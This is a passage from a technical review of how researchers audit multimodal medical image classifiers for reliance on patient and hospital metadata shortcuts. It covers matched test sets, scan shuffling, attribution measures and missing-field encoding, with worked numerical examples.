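This is a little odd, because an X-ray shows which bone it is, so an image branch that recognised bones reliably should gain little from the bone-type field. Farazi and Bithi also trained an image branch to name the bone, and it gave the correct bone, out of 17 types, an average probability of only about 0.41 to 0.53. The extra training still seemed to help, as macro-F1 among residual models without the bone-type field rose from 0.562 to 0.590. The model with the extra training had other changes too, but the field was probably supplying some information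 that the image branch could have learned from the scan.

They also changed the metadata in the test set. Without metadata, residual fusion fell from 0.601 to 0.573, still slightly above the 0.558 of the image-only model in that experiment, so its image branch had clearly learned from the images. This may not hold for plain concatenation, because training had hidden the metadata in a quarter of cases and given the image branch its own error signal. Giving patients each other's metadata lowered the score further, to 0.545. A version that reduced the metadata's correction when the image branch predicted a different bone fell less, from 0.585 to 0.564.

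All of these tests used X-rays from the same four hospitals as the training data. The dataset also has no patient identifiers, so X-rays of one patient may appear in both the training and test sets.

### When the baseline itself is weak

How well a metadata-only baseline performs depends on the model used. Hinterwimmer, Guenther and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of metadata in multimodal classification of bone tumours*, classified 1,785 X-rays from 804 patients into ten tumour types. The metadata were the patient's age and sex, the affected bone and the tumour's position on it. They tried two image networks, ResNet, a convolutional network that slides filters over the image, and NesT, which compares image patches with one another.

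| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.185 |
| ResNet, image only | 0.541 |
| ResNet, fused | 0.583 |
| NesT, image only | 0.628 |
| NesT, fused | 0.643 |

The baseline's accuracy of 0.185 is lower than the score of about 0.28 that a program would get by always answering osteochondroma, the tumour that 28.5% of the patients had. This may be because the baseline's training put extra weight on rare tumours. Its low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the table contains little information, or limit how much a fused classifier could take from it.

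Adding metadata appears to help modestly, by 4.2 percentage points for the weaker image network and 1.5 points for the stronger one. Hinterwimmer and colleagues report a gain of five points, but they compare a combination of five fused networks with a single image-only network, and combining networks usually raises accuracy by itself. For single NesT networks, the gain of 1.5 points is smaller than the standard deviation of about 2 points across training splits.

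They also used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, and found that age had more influence than the other metadata fields. They didn't use SHAP to compare the metadata with the X-ray.

A weak metadata baseline is more convincing when the fields themselves look harmless. Aşık, Yazıcı and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multimodal Fusion of Multi-Sequence MRI and Clinical Metadata*, classified shoulder MRI scans from 199 patients as showing a torn rotator cuff or not. Metadata alone gave an AUC of 0.610, compared with 0.983 for the best single type of MRI image. One of the fields was the year of the scan, a process variable that could act as a shortcut if, for example, most of the patients with tears had been scanned in the same year. They found tears in 49.7% of the patients from 2024 and 52.4% of those from 2025, a difference well within chance.

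The effect of the metadata depended on which images they were combined with. Adding them to one set of three image types raised the AUC by 0.026, while adding them to another combination lowered it by 0.019. A single comparison with and without metadata can therefore mislead, especially with only 199 patients.

### Blank scans and shuffled scans

Other audits change a trained model's inputs and measure the effect. In *iStructTab*, Habib, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) ran several such tests on a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses.

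| Input to the trained model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Patient's image and table | 85.2% |
| Patient's image, uninformative table | 83.4% |
| Patient's image, another patient's table | 82.4% |
| Blurred average image, patient's table | 66.4% |
| Another patient's image, patient's table | 53.9% |

Without a scan, the model scores 66.4%, about what it would score by always choosing the most common diagnosis. According to Thomas, who used the same collection, that diagnosis accounts for 6,705 of the 10,015 images, or 67%. Habib and colleagues take the 66.4% as evidence that the clinical fields are informative by themselves, but a simpler explanation is that the model falls back on the most common diagnosis.

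Replacing a patient's scan with another patient's lowers accuracy more than replacing it with a blank image. Given a blank image, the model gives its default answer, which is usually right. Another patient's scan gives it clear evidence for that patient's diagnosis, which is often different. Two random patients both have the most common diagnosis 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67), and matches on rarer diagnoses add a little, so a model that used only the image would score just under 50% on shuffled scans. This model scored 53.9%, which is close, so it relies mostly on the image.

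Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turned the shuffling test into a number:

perceptual score = (accuracy − accuracy with one input shuffled) / Z

Here Z is either the model's own accuracy or the gap between 100% and the accuracy of always choosing the most common class. For the skin-lesion model, the first choice gives 0.37 for the image and 0.03 for the table, and the second gives 0.95 and 0.08. Wu and colleagues' conditional utilisation rate has the same form as the score with the first choice, but it replaces an input with its average instead of shuffling it. Gat and colleagues applied their score to models that answer questions about pictures, and found that newer, more accurate models tended to rely less on the picture than older ones.

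Replacing a scan with a blank image or another patient's scan creates inputs unlike those in training. When Habib and colleagues gave their model blank grey images with shuffled tables, its average confidence rose to 99%, from 96% on real cases, so a blank image is clearly not a neutral input for this model. Shuffled scans are real, but they can create impossible combinations, such as a six-year-old's metadata with a scan of an 80-year-old's hip.

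Shuffling can also understate how much a model uses the scan. Suppose 10% of patients are diseased and a model diagnoses everyone perfectly from the scan alone. After shuffling, 81% of cases pair a healthy patient with a healthy scan and 1% pair a diseased patient with a diseased scan, so accuracy falls only to 82%. *SHAPE* (2022) addresses this by scoring swaps within a class separately from swaps between classes. *The Importance of Encoder Choice* (2026) draws 256 random partners for every test case to reduce the effect of chance pairings.

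Auditors can also shuffle a single field. In the skin-lesion model, the most influential field was "dx_type"; shuffling it lowered performance by 1.6 percentage points. Its name suggests that it records how doctors reached the diagnosis. If so, it was filled in after imaging and should not have been in the table, and auditors would have missed it by shuffling only the whole table, because the total effect was so small.

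### A model that ignored the scan

Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are You Looking at?*, measured how much of a model's output depends on each input. They hide one patch of the scan or one entry of the table at a time, record how far the output moves, and add up the movements for each input. If D_scan and D_table are these totals, averaged over patients, then

share of the scan = D_scan / (D_scan + D_table)

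They applied this to two medical tasks that combine images with tabular data. One was to diagnose eye diseases from photographs of the retina, and the other was to predict how long patients with head and neck cancer would go without a relapse, using tumour outlines in CT scans. For each task they trained two fused models, one with a ResNet image branch and one with a vision transformer related to NesT. Scores are AUC for the eye task and the concordance index for the cancer task.

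| Task and image branch | Share of scan | Fused | Scan alone | Table alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes, ResNet | 0.92 | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.669 |
| Eyes, transformer | 0.67 | 0.798 | 0.724 | 0.669 |
| Cancer, ResNet | 0.65 | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.572 |
| Cancer, transformer | 0.00 | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.572 |

The last row shows a model that ignores the scan. The same transformer did better with the scan alone (0.678) than the fused model did with both inputs (0.605), so the scan contained useful information. The ResNet version used the scan heavily, so the data did not force this outcome. This is about as clear an example of a model ignoring the scan as an audit can give, although with 355 training patients and 89 test patients the scores are uncertain.

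Gapp and colleagues also trained models on chest X-rays together with the radiologist's written report, a post-imaging input. They deleted the names of the diagnoses from the reports, but the text alone still reached an AUC of up to 0.941, compared with at most 0.677 for the X-ray alone. The X-ray's share was 0.02 in one fused model and 0.59 in another. The second model scored 0.892, lower than the 0.921 of the same kind of text model without the X-ray. A scan with a large share changes the output a lot, but may make it less accurate.

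A simpler version of this measure removes each input as a whole. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Phyllodes Tumor Classification from Ultrasound and Clinical Data* (2025) puts the ultrasound image's share at 63% for phyllodes tumours, a type of breast tumour. But *Loud or Silent?* (2026) points out that with only two inputs, removing one is the same as using the other alone. In that case, splitting an individual prediction into two shares adds little to a blank-image test.

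### Why large weights prove little

An auditor can also examine the weights of the final classifier. Thomas compared these weights with and without metadata, using frozen image features from eight networks. Adding the metadata shrank the weights on the image features by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The weights on the metadata were much larger.

Most scores rose at the same time. For skin lesions, nearly every network improved on nearly every measure. The results were more mixed for heart recordings, which Thomas had converted into images. Networks trained further on those images gained up to 35% on some measures. For networks trained only on everyday photographs, accuracy rose, but most other measures changed little or fell sharply.

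These results don't establish that the classifier switched from the image to the table, because the size of a weight depends on the units of its input. A weight of 0.05 on age in years has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on age in decades. Thomas entered numerical fields without scaling them, replaced categories with index numbers and coded missing values as −1, so the weights aren't comparable with one another or with those on the image features.

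The number of image features matters too. Suppose there are 512 of them, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.01. If they are uncorrelated, their total contribution has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √512, or 0.23. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 5.1. A sex field coded 0 or 1 with a weight of 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so with the same weights, the image could matter half as much as the patient's sex or ten times as much. Comparing the spread of the whole image term, w_I·f(image), with the spread of w_M·m would avoid both problems.

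Unscaled fields may even have caused some of the shrinkage. Gradient descent needs steps small enough for the field with the largest values, which can leave the weights on other inputs almost unchanged. Thomas stopped training after at most 2,000 passes through the data, so some image weights may still have been growing.

The weights did reveal one problem in the heart model. The recording device and the nurse who operated it both had noticeable weights, although Thomas had meant to leave out facts about how staff made the recordings. These variables would mean nothing at another hospital. The numbers assigned to devices and nurses are also arbitrary, so a weight that treats nurse 8 as twice nurse 4 can only reflect a pattern in this dataset.

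Thomas froze the image features before adding the metadata, so even with properly scaled fields, the weights couldn't show that the image branch had been neglected during training.

### Metadata as grey bars

*Barttender* (Singla, Isaac and Patel, 2024) makes X-rays and metadata easier to compare as inputs by drawing the metadata into the image. Each field becomes a bar beside the X-ray, shaded from white for the lowest value to black for the highest, with red for a missing value. The bars take up about a fifth of the image. One convolutional network trains on X-rays with bars, and another, the metadata-only baseline, trains on blank images with the same bars.

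This was tried on two large collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC. The bars for CheXpert showed only age, race and sex. The MIMIC test used 2,667 cases, with eight bars for age, vital signs and laboratory values.

| Collection and condition | AUC, blank image with bars | AUC, X-ray with bars |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, enlarged heart | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| CheXpert, fluid around the lungs | 0.53 | 0.82 |
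| CheXpert, pneumonia | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| MIMIC, enlarged heart | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Drawing the fields as bars doesn't seem to lose much information. Logistic regression on the fields scored 0.57 for predicting an enlarged heart in CheXpert and 0.70 in MIMIC, close to the results for blank images with bars.

On CheXpert, age, race and sex barely predicted these diagnoses, so they offered hardly any shortcut. The MIMIC fields were more predictive but added little to the X-ray, since the model reached 0.84 on X-rays without any bars. The fields seem redundant because an X-ray shows the size of the heart directly, so a model that reads it well gains little from laboratory values.

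Singla and colleagues also wanted to know which parts of the picture each prediction depends on. They began with attribution maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects the output. One common method uses the gradient, meaning how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. They blur the map, keep the top 10% or so of pixels, and calculate for each region (the X-ray or one of the bars)

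gIoU = average over test images of (p × overlap / union)

where p is the average intensity of the top pixels in the region. The overlap is the area that the region shares with the top pixels, and the union is the area that the two cover together.

The formula favours small regions. Suppose the X-ray fills 80% of the picture, each of eight bars fills 2.5%, and the top pixels make up 10%. The X-ray's ratio is at most 10/80, or 0.125, even if it contains all the top pixels, while a bar completely covered by top pixels gets 2.5/10, or 0.25. The X-ray still scored 0.070 on MIMIC with one attribution method, compared with 0.005 for glucose, the highest-scoring bar, so its lead is probably real.

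The rankings of the individual fields are much less reliable. In the network with blank images, glucose ranked first and age last. Logistic regression ranked age first and glucose last, and a model made of decision trees also put glucose last. Singla and colleagues suggest that the three models may have learned different rules, but the attribution maps may also be wrong. The researchers warn that such maps can be inconsistent and that gIoU doesn't support causal claims.

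For some patients, the bar encoding the metadata had an attribution score about as high as the X-ray's. Singla and colleagues conclude that the metadata were essential for those predictions, but an attribution map can't establish that. Changing the bar and running the model again would test it. Aşık and colleagues used such maps only to check that their model responded to the shoulder and not to the empty background.

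### Scores that fit more than one explanation

A strong metadata-only baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but a classifier that combines metadata with images may not have used it. In the skin-lesion experiments of *JI-ADF* (2026), for instance, metadata alone predicted about as well as ordinary photographs, yet adding metadata to two types of photograph left the AUC unchanged at 0.866. The baseline can't show whether the combined model used metadata in place of information available in the photographs.

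A small gain from adding the scan is just as ambiguous. The scan may repeat information already in the metadata, or the model's image branch may be too weak to use what the scan adds. For the cancer model that ignored its scans, a second network scored higher on the same data, which showed that the first model's image branch was weak.

Shuffling the scans doesn't resolve this, because a model can rely on a scan that adds nothing. Suppose the image branch has learned to estimate a metadata value M, such as age, and its estimate I is always exactly right. Then these two models make identical predictions:

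score = M

score = 0.5·M + 0.5·I

Shuffling the scans doesn't change the top model's predictions, but it randomizes half of the bottom model's score. Yet the scan gives neither model any information that isn't already in the table. The difference between the models would matter at a hospital that doesn't record M, because only the bottom model would still work there.

A model that extracts only the patient's age from a scan is not detecting disease, but an audit that attributes every effect of the pixels to "the image" counts this as proper use of the scan. Distinguishing the use of age from the use of signs of disease requires a matched test set, in which patients differ in disease but have similar metadata.

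## Matched test sets: what remains when patient and hospital variables are balanced

Badgeley and colleagues built such test sets for hip fractures. They collected 23,602 X-rays of 9,024 patients from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. A program that read the radiologists' notes labeled about 3% of the X-rays as fractures. For each X-ray, they also had five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 process variables, such as the department, the scanner model, the technician, the radiation dose and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority.

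The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and passed it through Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on everyday photographs. They kept the network's filters fixed and compressed its 2,048 image features into ten principal components, numbers that capture the main ways the X-rays differ. They then trained a linear classifier to predict fractures from these ten numbers, from the metadata, or from both concatenated. The training set had 17,587 X-rays but only 572 fractures, and the test set had 5,970 X-rays with 207 fractures.

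### What the image added to the table

| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient traits | 0.79 |
| Process variables | 0.89 |
| Image and patient traits | 0.86 |
| Patient traits and process variables | 0.87 |
| All three | 0.91 |

Process variables predicted fractures much better than the X-ray did. The researchers used only variables that staff know when they take the X-ray, so the radiologist's reading can't have influenced them. A more likely explanation is that doctors who suspect a fracture send the patient to particular departments and scanners.

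Adding the image to the process variables did not improve the classifier's performance (p = 0.97), partly because those variables already contained much of the information it received from the image. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers that represented the image, and it accounted for 59% of the variation in the first.

The image seems to help when added to process variables and patient traits, since it raises the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. But 0.87 is a poor baseline, because the process variables scored 0.89 without the patient traits. The model with all the inputs beat that by only 0.02, and some of that gain may have come from the patient traits.

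### Removing the table doesn't remove the shortcut

Even if developers leave out the metadata table, an image-only model could still use the same shortcuts. The image features alone predicted all 19 patient and process variables better than chance, including the scanner's manufacturer (AUC 0.98) and the priority mark (0.79), and 15 of those variables were associated with fracture.

Badgeley and colleagues paired each X-ray that had a fracture with the most similar X-ray that didn't. They measured similarity with Gower's method, which gives each variable a distance from 0 to 1 and averages these distances. For a numeric variable, the distance is the difference between the two patients' values divided by the variable's range. For a categorical variable, it is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. Suppose two patients of the same sex are 80 and 70 years old, ages in the dataset span 80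 years, and the patients were X-rayed on different scanners. The overall distance is then (0 + 0.125 + 1)/3, or 0.375.

They made several test sets in this way, matching on more variables each time, and ran the same image-only model on all of them.

| Test set | X-rays | Patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,970 | 2,256 | 0.78 |
| Fractures and random controls | 416 | 275 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 252 | 0.76 |
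| Matched on all patient traits | 416 | 217 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and process variables | 411 | 186 | 0.52 |

The random controls show that the smaller size of the test set and its higher share of fractures made no real difference. Matching only on age and sex, as many studies do, would have missed the problem. Matching on all the patient traits lowered the AUC to 0.67, but this also happened to equalise the odds of fracture between the two most used scanners, so the scanner may explain part of the drop. When all the patient and hospital variables were matched, the model did no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58).

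Errors in the labels probably lowered all these scores. The program that read the notes assigned one label to a whole examination, and a fracture may not be visible on every X-ray in it. But if 30% of the X-rays labelled as fractures showed no fracture, a perfect detector would still have an AUC of 0.85 (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5), so label errors can't explain an AUC of 0.52.

The result is strong evidence that this model predicted fractures mainly through patient and process variables, but weaker evidence that networks rely on such shortcuts when they could learn the disease instead. This classifier may never have received enough information to detect a fracture. A thin fracture line may disappear when an X-ray is shrunk to 299 pixels across, the fixed filters were learned from everyday photographs, and keeping ten components preserves large differences between X-rays better than small ones.

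A hidden shortcut can also lead a doctor who uses the model's score to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient's age doubles the odds of a fracture, and the model has already inferred the age from the bones. A doctor who then adjusts the score for age multiplies the odds by four instead of two. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that treats the model's score and the patient traits as independent evidence. The formula reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a classifier trained on both together. With process variables included, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91, so the loss in AUC was small.

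### A fracture detector that passed the test

The same paper includes a model that did not depend on the matched variables. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues trained it on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia for *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (2017). When Badgeley and colleagues retested its predictions, the AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls.

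The Adelaide network had a much better chance than the New York model of learning what a fracture looks like. It trained on roughly 5,000 fractures, about nine times as many. A separate network first located the neck of the femur and cropped the X-ray to a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels around it. This gave the classifier nearly 12 times as many pixels as the New York model, for a smaller area, and removed the edges of the X-ray, where scanner-specific marks often appear. A radiologist had also corrected many of the labels, and the classifier had to learn to locate fractures as well as detect them.

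Any of these differences between the two models could explain the contrast, as could differences between the hospitals, and the comparison can't show which mattered most. Process variables were more strongly associated with fracture in New York, perhaps because those X-rays came from a wider range of departments.

The Adelaide test also matched on fewer variables. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* that the hospital's dataset didn't include the scanner model. Matching therefore couldn't rule out a shortcut based on it. But such a shortcut is unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.99, because all the process variables together reached only 0.89 in New York, where their links with fracture were stronger.

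Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also ran their hip-fracture detector on 81 hip X-rays from Stanford without retraining it, and the AUC was 0.980 (95% confidence interval 0.931 to 1.000). However, the threshold they had chosen in Adelaide gave a substantially different balance between missed fractures and false alarms at Stanford. The detector also made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so a matched test that reports only AUC would not reveal the problem with the threshold.

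### What matching can and can't show

Probability theory makes clear what matching removes. For a patient with metadata m,

log odds(disease | scan, m) = log odds(disease | m) + log [P(scan | disease, m) / P(scan | no disease, m)]

The first term on the right is the starting risk given the metadata, in log odds, and the second is the evidence from the scan. In a perfectly matched test set, half the patients with any given metadata have the disease, so the first term is zero for everyone and a model can do better than chance only by using the scan.

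But the first term may contain real medical knowledge. Thin bones are visible on an X-ray and make a fracture more likely. A model should use this information, but it helps less when the controls are equally old and frail. Matching on symptoms and process variables can make the test harder still. If doctors mark an order as a priority because the patient can't stand, the matched controls will include more people with other serious hip problems, whose X-rays are harder to tell from those of fractures. Even a good model's AUC should therefore drop moderately. A drop to chance is much harder to explain this way, especially since the Adelaide detector's performance barely changed.

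Matching can also understate how well a model's image features detect disease, because a model that has learned a shortcut still uses it on the matched test set, where it only adds noise. Suppose scores are normally distributed, and the part that responds to fractures has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 1 point higher for patients with fractures. That part alone gives an AUC of 0.76. Adding a scanner effect with a standard deviation of 3 lowers the AUC on the matched set to 0.59. Comparing each fracture patient only with their own matched control would largely cancel the scanner effect and bring the AUC back to about 0.76. Badgeley and colleagues report the AUC for the whole matched set, so their 0.52 doesn't completely rule out a weak fracture signal in the image features.

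Sample size is another limitation. The fully matched set had 411 X-rays from only 186 patients. The usual confidence interval for an AUC is calculated as if every X-ray were independent, so the real uncertainty is greater than the interval of 0.46 to 0.58 suggests. With about 28 fracture-free X-rays available for each fracture, even the closest match could still differ on several variables. The researchers also had to estimate missing values, including some patients' body mass index.

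Researchers can match only on variables that the hospital recorded. This limitation matters most when a model still performs well after matching, because it could be relying on an unrecorded variable. It matters less when a model's performance falls to chance, as the New York model's did.

### Early work on discouraging the shortcut

A year after the hip-fracture study, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, deliberately created shortcuts and tried to prevent networks from using them. They selected training X-rays so that a patient trait matched the diagnosis perfectly. In one dataset, sex alone was enough to identify who had pneumonia. They then tested the network on patients for whom the trait and the diagnosis were unrelated. On X-rays from MIMIC, the AUC for pneumonia was 0.53, compared with 0.78 for a network trained without the link.

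As a remedy, the researchers first train the network to detect pneumonia, a related diagnosis, on data in which pneumonia has no link with the trait. They then freeze the network's filters and train only the final layer to detect heart failure, using the data with the shortcut. Clinicians look for some of the same signs in both conditions, such as fluid in the lungs, so the filters should still be useful.

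The table gives the results when age was the shortcut. The last column shows how well the heart-failure score separates older patients from younger ones.

| Training | AUC for heart failure | AUC for age |
|---|---|---|
| All layers on the skewed data | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Large chest X-ray collections, then all layers on the skewed data | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Large chest X-ray collections, then only the final layer | 0.78 | 0.77 |
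| The same collections, then pneumonia, then only the final layer | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Most of the improvement came before the pneumonia step, from pretraining on other chest X-rays and freezing the filters. The test set had only 111 patients, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The method reduced the model's reliance on age but did not eliminate it. The final model still gave older patients higher scores, even though age and heart failure were unrelated in the test set. Some of that difference could be legitimate if signs such as an enlarged heart are more common with age.

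It also needs a suitable first diagnosis. In one version of the experiment, the shortcut was a slight difference in blurring, and Jabbour and colleagues gradually linked the blur to pneumonia as well. When that link was strong and the blur was easy to detect, most of the benefit disappeared.

### When a network could have learned the disease

*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) addresses a gap in the hip-fracture study by using networks that could learn the disease from the same kind of scan. The networks were trained to detect tumours in slices of breast MRI scans. In one training set, every slice with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. A ResNet trained on this set reached 99% accuracy on validation data with the same link between scanner and tumour, but only 52% on a random set of patients. Another ResNet, trained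 on fewer slices but without the link, reached 77%. The first network had therefore learned to distinguish the scanners, even though a network could learn to detect the tumours. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results.

Linking tumours to ethnicity, menopause or the planned type of surgery in the same way did much less damage, and accuracy on the random patients stayed between 69% and 77%. A perfect link in the training data is therefore not enough to produce a complete shortcut. The variable also has to be easier to detect in the scan than the disease. Field strength met that condition, although people can't tell the two kinds of scan apart.

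*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks could identify a patient's sex and race from a brain MRI scan. When the training data linked sex to Alzheimer's disease and the test data reversed the link, diagnosis became clearly less accurate. Race had a smaller effect, but there were few Black patients and the imbalance was less severe.

To look for the brain regions involved, the researchers ranked regions by their importance to the skewed diagnosis model and to a model that predicts sex or race. They subtracted an ordinary diagnosis model's ranks from each, then correlated the two sets of differences. For the ResNet, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 in the two sex experiments and 0.32 for race. These are weaker evidence than they appear, because subtracting the same ranks from two unrelated lists produces a correlation of about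 0.5 by itself. A further test that accounted for this supported the finding in only three of six comparisons.

### Information that a network contains but may not use

Many networks encode patient traits they were not trained to detect. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested five large pretrained networks and found that a separate classifier could predict sex from their image features with a balanced accuracy of 0.68 to 0.95. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found that age and sex could be predicted above chance from every model it examined.

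This doesn't mean the networks use those traits to make a diagnosis. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of ordinary photographs, therefore separately measures how accurately a simple classifier can recover the camera or processing settings and how much those settings interfere with recognising what is in the picture.

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network uses age by varying how much information about age its features contain. They added a second output that predicts the patient's age from the image features. Training can reward the network for predicting age accurately, which adds information about age to the features, or penalise it for doing so, which removes some. They trained 125 versions of a model that detects fluid around the lungs and checked whether versions with more information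 about age also had error rates that varied more with age.

The rank correlation was 0.67 in absolute value when the training data strongly linked age to the disease. It was 0.22 on the original data, where patients with fluid were only about three years older on average, and there was no significant correlation when the researchers balanced the ages.

Among models whose features predicted age equally well, to within about nine years, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on skewed data. How accurately age can be predicted from a model's features is therefore a poor indicator of whether the model misuses age.

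This method has an advantage over matching when a trait is also a real risk factor, because it shows how accuracy changes as information about the trait is removed. In the original chest X-ray data, removing information about age made the error rates slightly more even but lowered overall performance. The method can also provide evidence against a suspected shortcut. A skin model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. But changing the amount of age information did not significantly affect the difference in sensitivity, so Brown and colleagues concluded that the difference had another main cause.

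Training 125 models is expensive. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) proposes a cheaper test that needs only one trained network. It freezes the image features and trains a new linear classifier to predict, for example, the scanner. It then compares the weights of that classifier, w_S, with those of the diagnostic classifier, w_D:

cosine similarity = (w_D·w_S) / (length of w_D × length of w_S)

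A value near 0 means the two classifiers weight the features in unrelated ways, and a value near 1 means they weight them almost identically. Before the comparison, the method expresses the weights in terms of the principal components of the features, so that directions in which the scans hardly vary don't affect the value.

The paper applied this to a network that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. The network's features predicted the scanner with an AUC of 0.91, but the similarity between the two sets of weights was close to zero. When the training data linked body parts to particular scanners, the similarity rose, as it should if the method works. In a separate model that predicts premature birth, the features predicted the scanner with an AUC of 0.77, but the scanner had only a weak similarity to the prediction, while cervical length, an established risk factor,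 had a moderate similarity.

The paper treats the strong similarity between birth weight and the prediction of premature birth as meaningless because the birth weight classifier reached an AUC of only 0.61. The similarity measure also doesn't show whether a network uses the scanner to identify the body part or the body part to identify the scanner.

The paper goes too far in concluding that a low similarity between the two classifiers' weights rules out a shortcut. Suppose two image features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The diagnostic classifier uses only the first and the scanner classifier only the second. The similarity of their weights is 0, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.9, so the diagnosis depends heavily on the scanner. Using principal components doesn't solve this. The method keeps enough components to cover 99% of the variation, and the smaller of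 the two holds 5%, so it keeps both. A more direct check is to compare the diagnostic scores of patients who have the same true diagnosis but whose scans came from different scanners.

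## Tests that withhold or change the clinical fields

Some tests keep the same patients, unlike a matched test set, and change their clinical fields by deleting entries or using records from a site that fills them in differently. This is the most direct way to find out whether a fused classifier can work without its metadata. The result depends partly on what replaces a missing entry, because a network requires a number for every input.

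### What the network receives when a field is blank

Suppose a model computes

score = −6 + 0.08·age + 0.5·(image score)

A 70-year-old whose image score is 2 gets a total of 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of 65%. The table shows the result for the same patient and scan when the age is missing.

| Number entered for age | Score | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (the true age) | 0.6 | 65% |
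| 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| −1 | −5.08 | 0.6% |
| 60 (the average age) | −0.2 | 45% |

If a missing age is entered as 0, the model treats the patient as a newborn. The image score would then have to reach 12 to bring the probability up to 50%, compared with 0.8 when the model has the true age. Thomas's code for missing values, −1, causes the same problem. Entering the average age is safer, but a 30-year-old with the same scan would also get 45%, instead of the 7% the model would give with the true age.

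Replacing a withheld age with 0 is harmless if developers standardise the ages first, because 0 then represents the average age. In a one-hot encoded field, all zeros mean that no category applies. If every training record was complete, the network was not trained on that pattern, and its response could be unpredictable.

Developers can also add a flag, an extra input that is 1 when the entry is missing and 0 otherwise. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* gives the network both the value and a flag for age, and adds an "unknown" category for sex and for body site. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Edema Classification* (2026) substitutes a placeholder vector, which the network learns during training, for patients with no tabular data.

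A flag lets the network learn a separate correction for patients with a missing entry, which can become a shortcut. Suppose staff at the training hospital skip the form when a patient is very ill. The model might fill in an age of 60 and learn a weight of 2 for the flag, which raises the patient's predicted probability of disease from 45% to 86%. That could be right at this hospital. But at another hospital, where the software doesn't export ages, the model would add 2 to every patient's log-odds, multiplying the predicted odds of disease by 7.4. The AUC would not change, because the patients' ranking stays the same.

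Leaving out the flag for missing values doesn't fully hide which entries are missing. If missing ages are replaced with the average, 60.4, and real ages are whole numbers, a network with nonlinear layers can learn that 60.4 means "missing".

### Blanks that reveal the diagnosis

Missing clinical fields can be very informative, as a public collection of skin photographs shows. *PAD-UFES-20* (Pacheco, Lima and colleagues, 2020) describes 2,298 smartphone photos of 1,641 lesions from 1,373 patients of a free treatment programme in Brazil. The photos cover six diagnoses, three of them cancers. Age and body region are always present, but most other fields depend on what the patient answered at the appointment.

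*PRIMA* (2026) reports that cancer history, skin cancer history, skin type and access to a sewage system are each missing for 37.65% of lesions, while bleeding is missing for only 0.32%. The identical rates suggest that the four fields are missing together because some patients lack a whole block of the questionnaire.

Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, used four of the six diagnoses and published separate counts for men and women. Subtracting these from the totals gives the photos with no recorded sex:

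| Diagnosis | Sex recorded | Sex missing |
|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma or melanoma (cancers) | 897 | 0 |
| Nevus or benign keratosis | 122 | 357 |

A program that checked only whether the sex field was blank, calling the lesion benign if it was and cancerous if it wasn't, would be right for 91% of these photos.

Pacheco and colleagues report that every cancer in the collection was biopsied, whereas dermatologists diagnosed many benign lesions by agreement at the appointment. The sex field was probably blank more often for benign lesions because patients who went on to surgery had fuller records. A blank field therefore reflects how the clinic handled the patient, and suggests that the doctors weren't worried. At a clinic that records everyone's sex, a rule that reads a filled field as cancer would call every lesion a cancer.

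A network appears to have learned a rule of this kind in a 2019 competition. Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues trained on 25,331 magnified skin images from eight classes (*Skin Lesion Classification Using Ensembles of Multi-Resolution EfficientNets with Meta Data*, 2019). The test set also contained a ninth class, "unknown", for which the organisers provided no training examples. The team added 353 images of their own for this class, but had no metadata for them.

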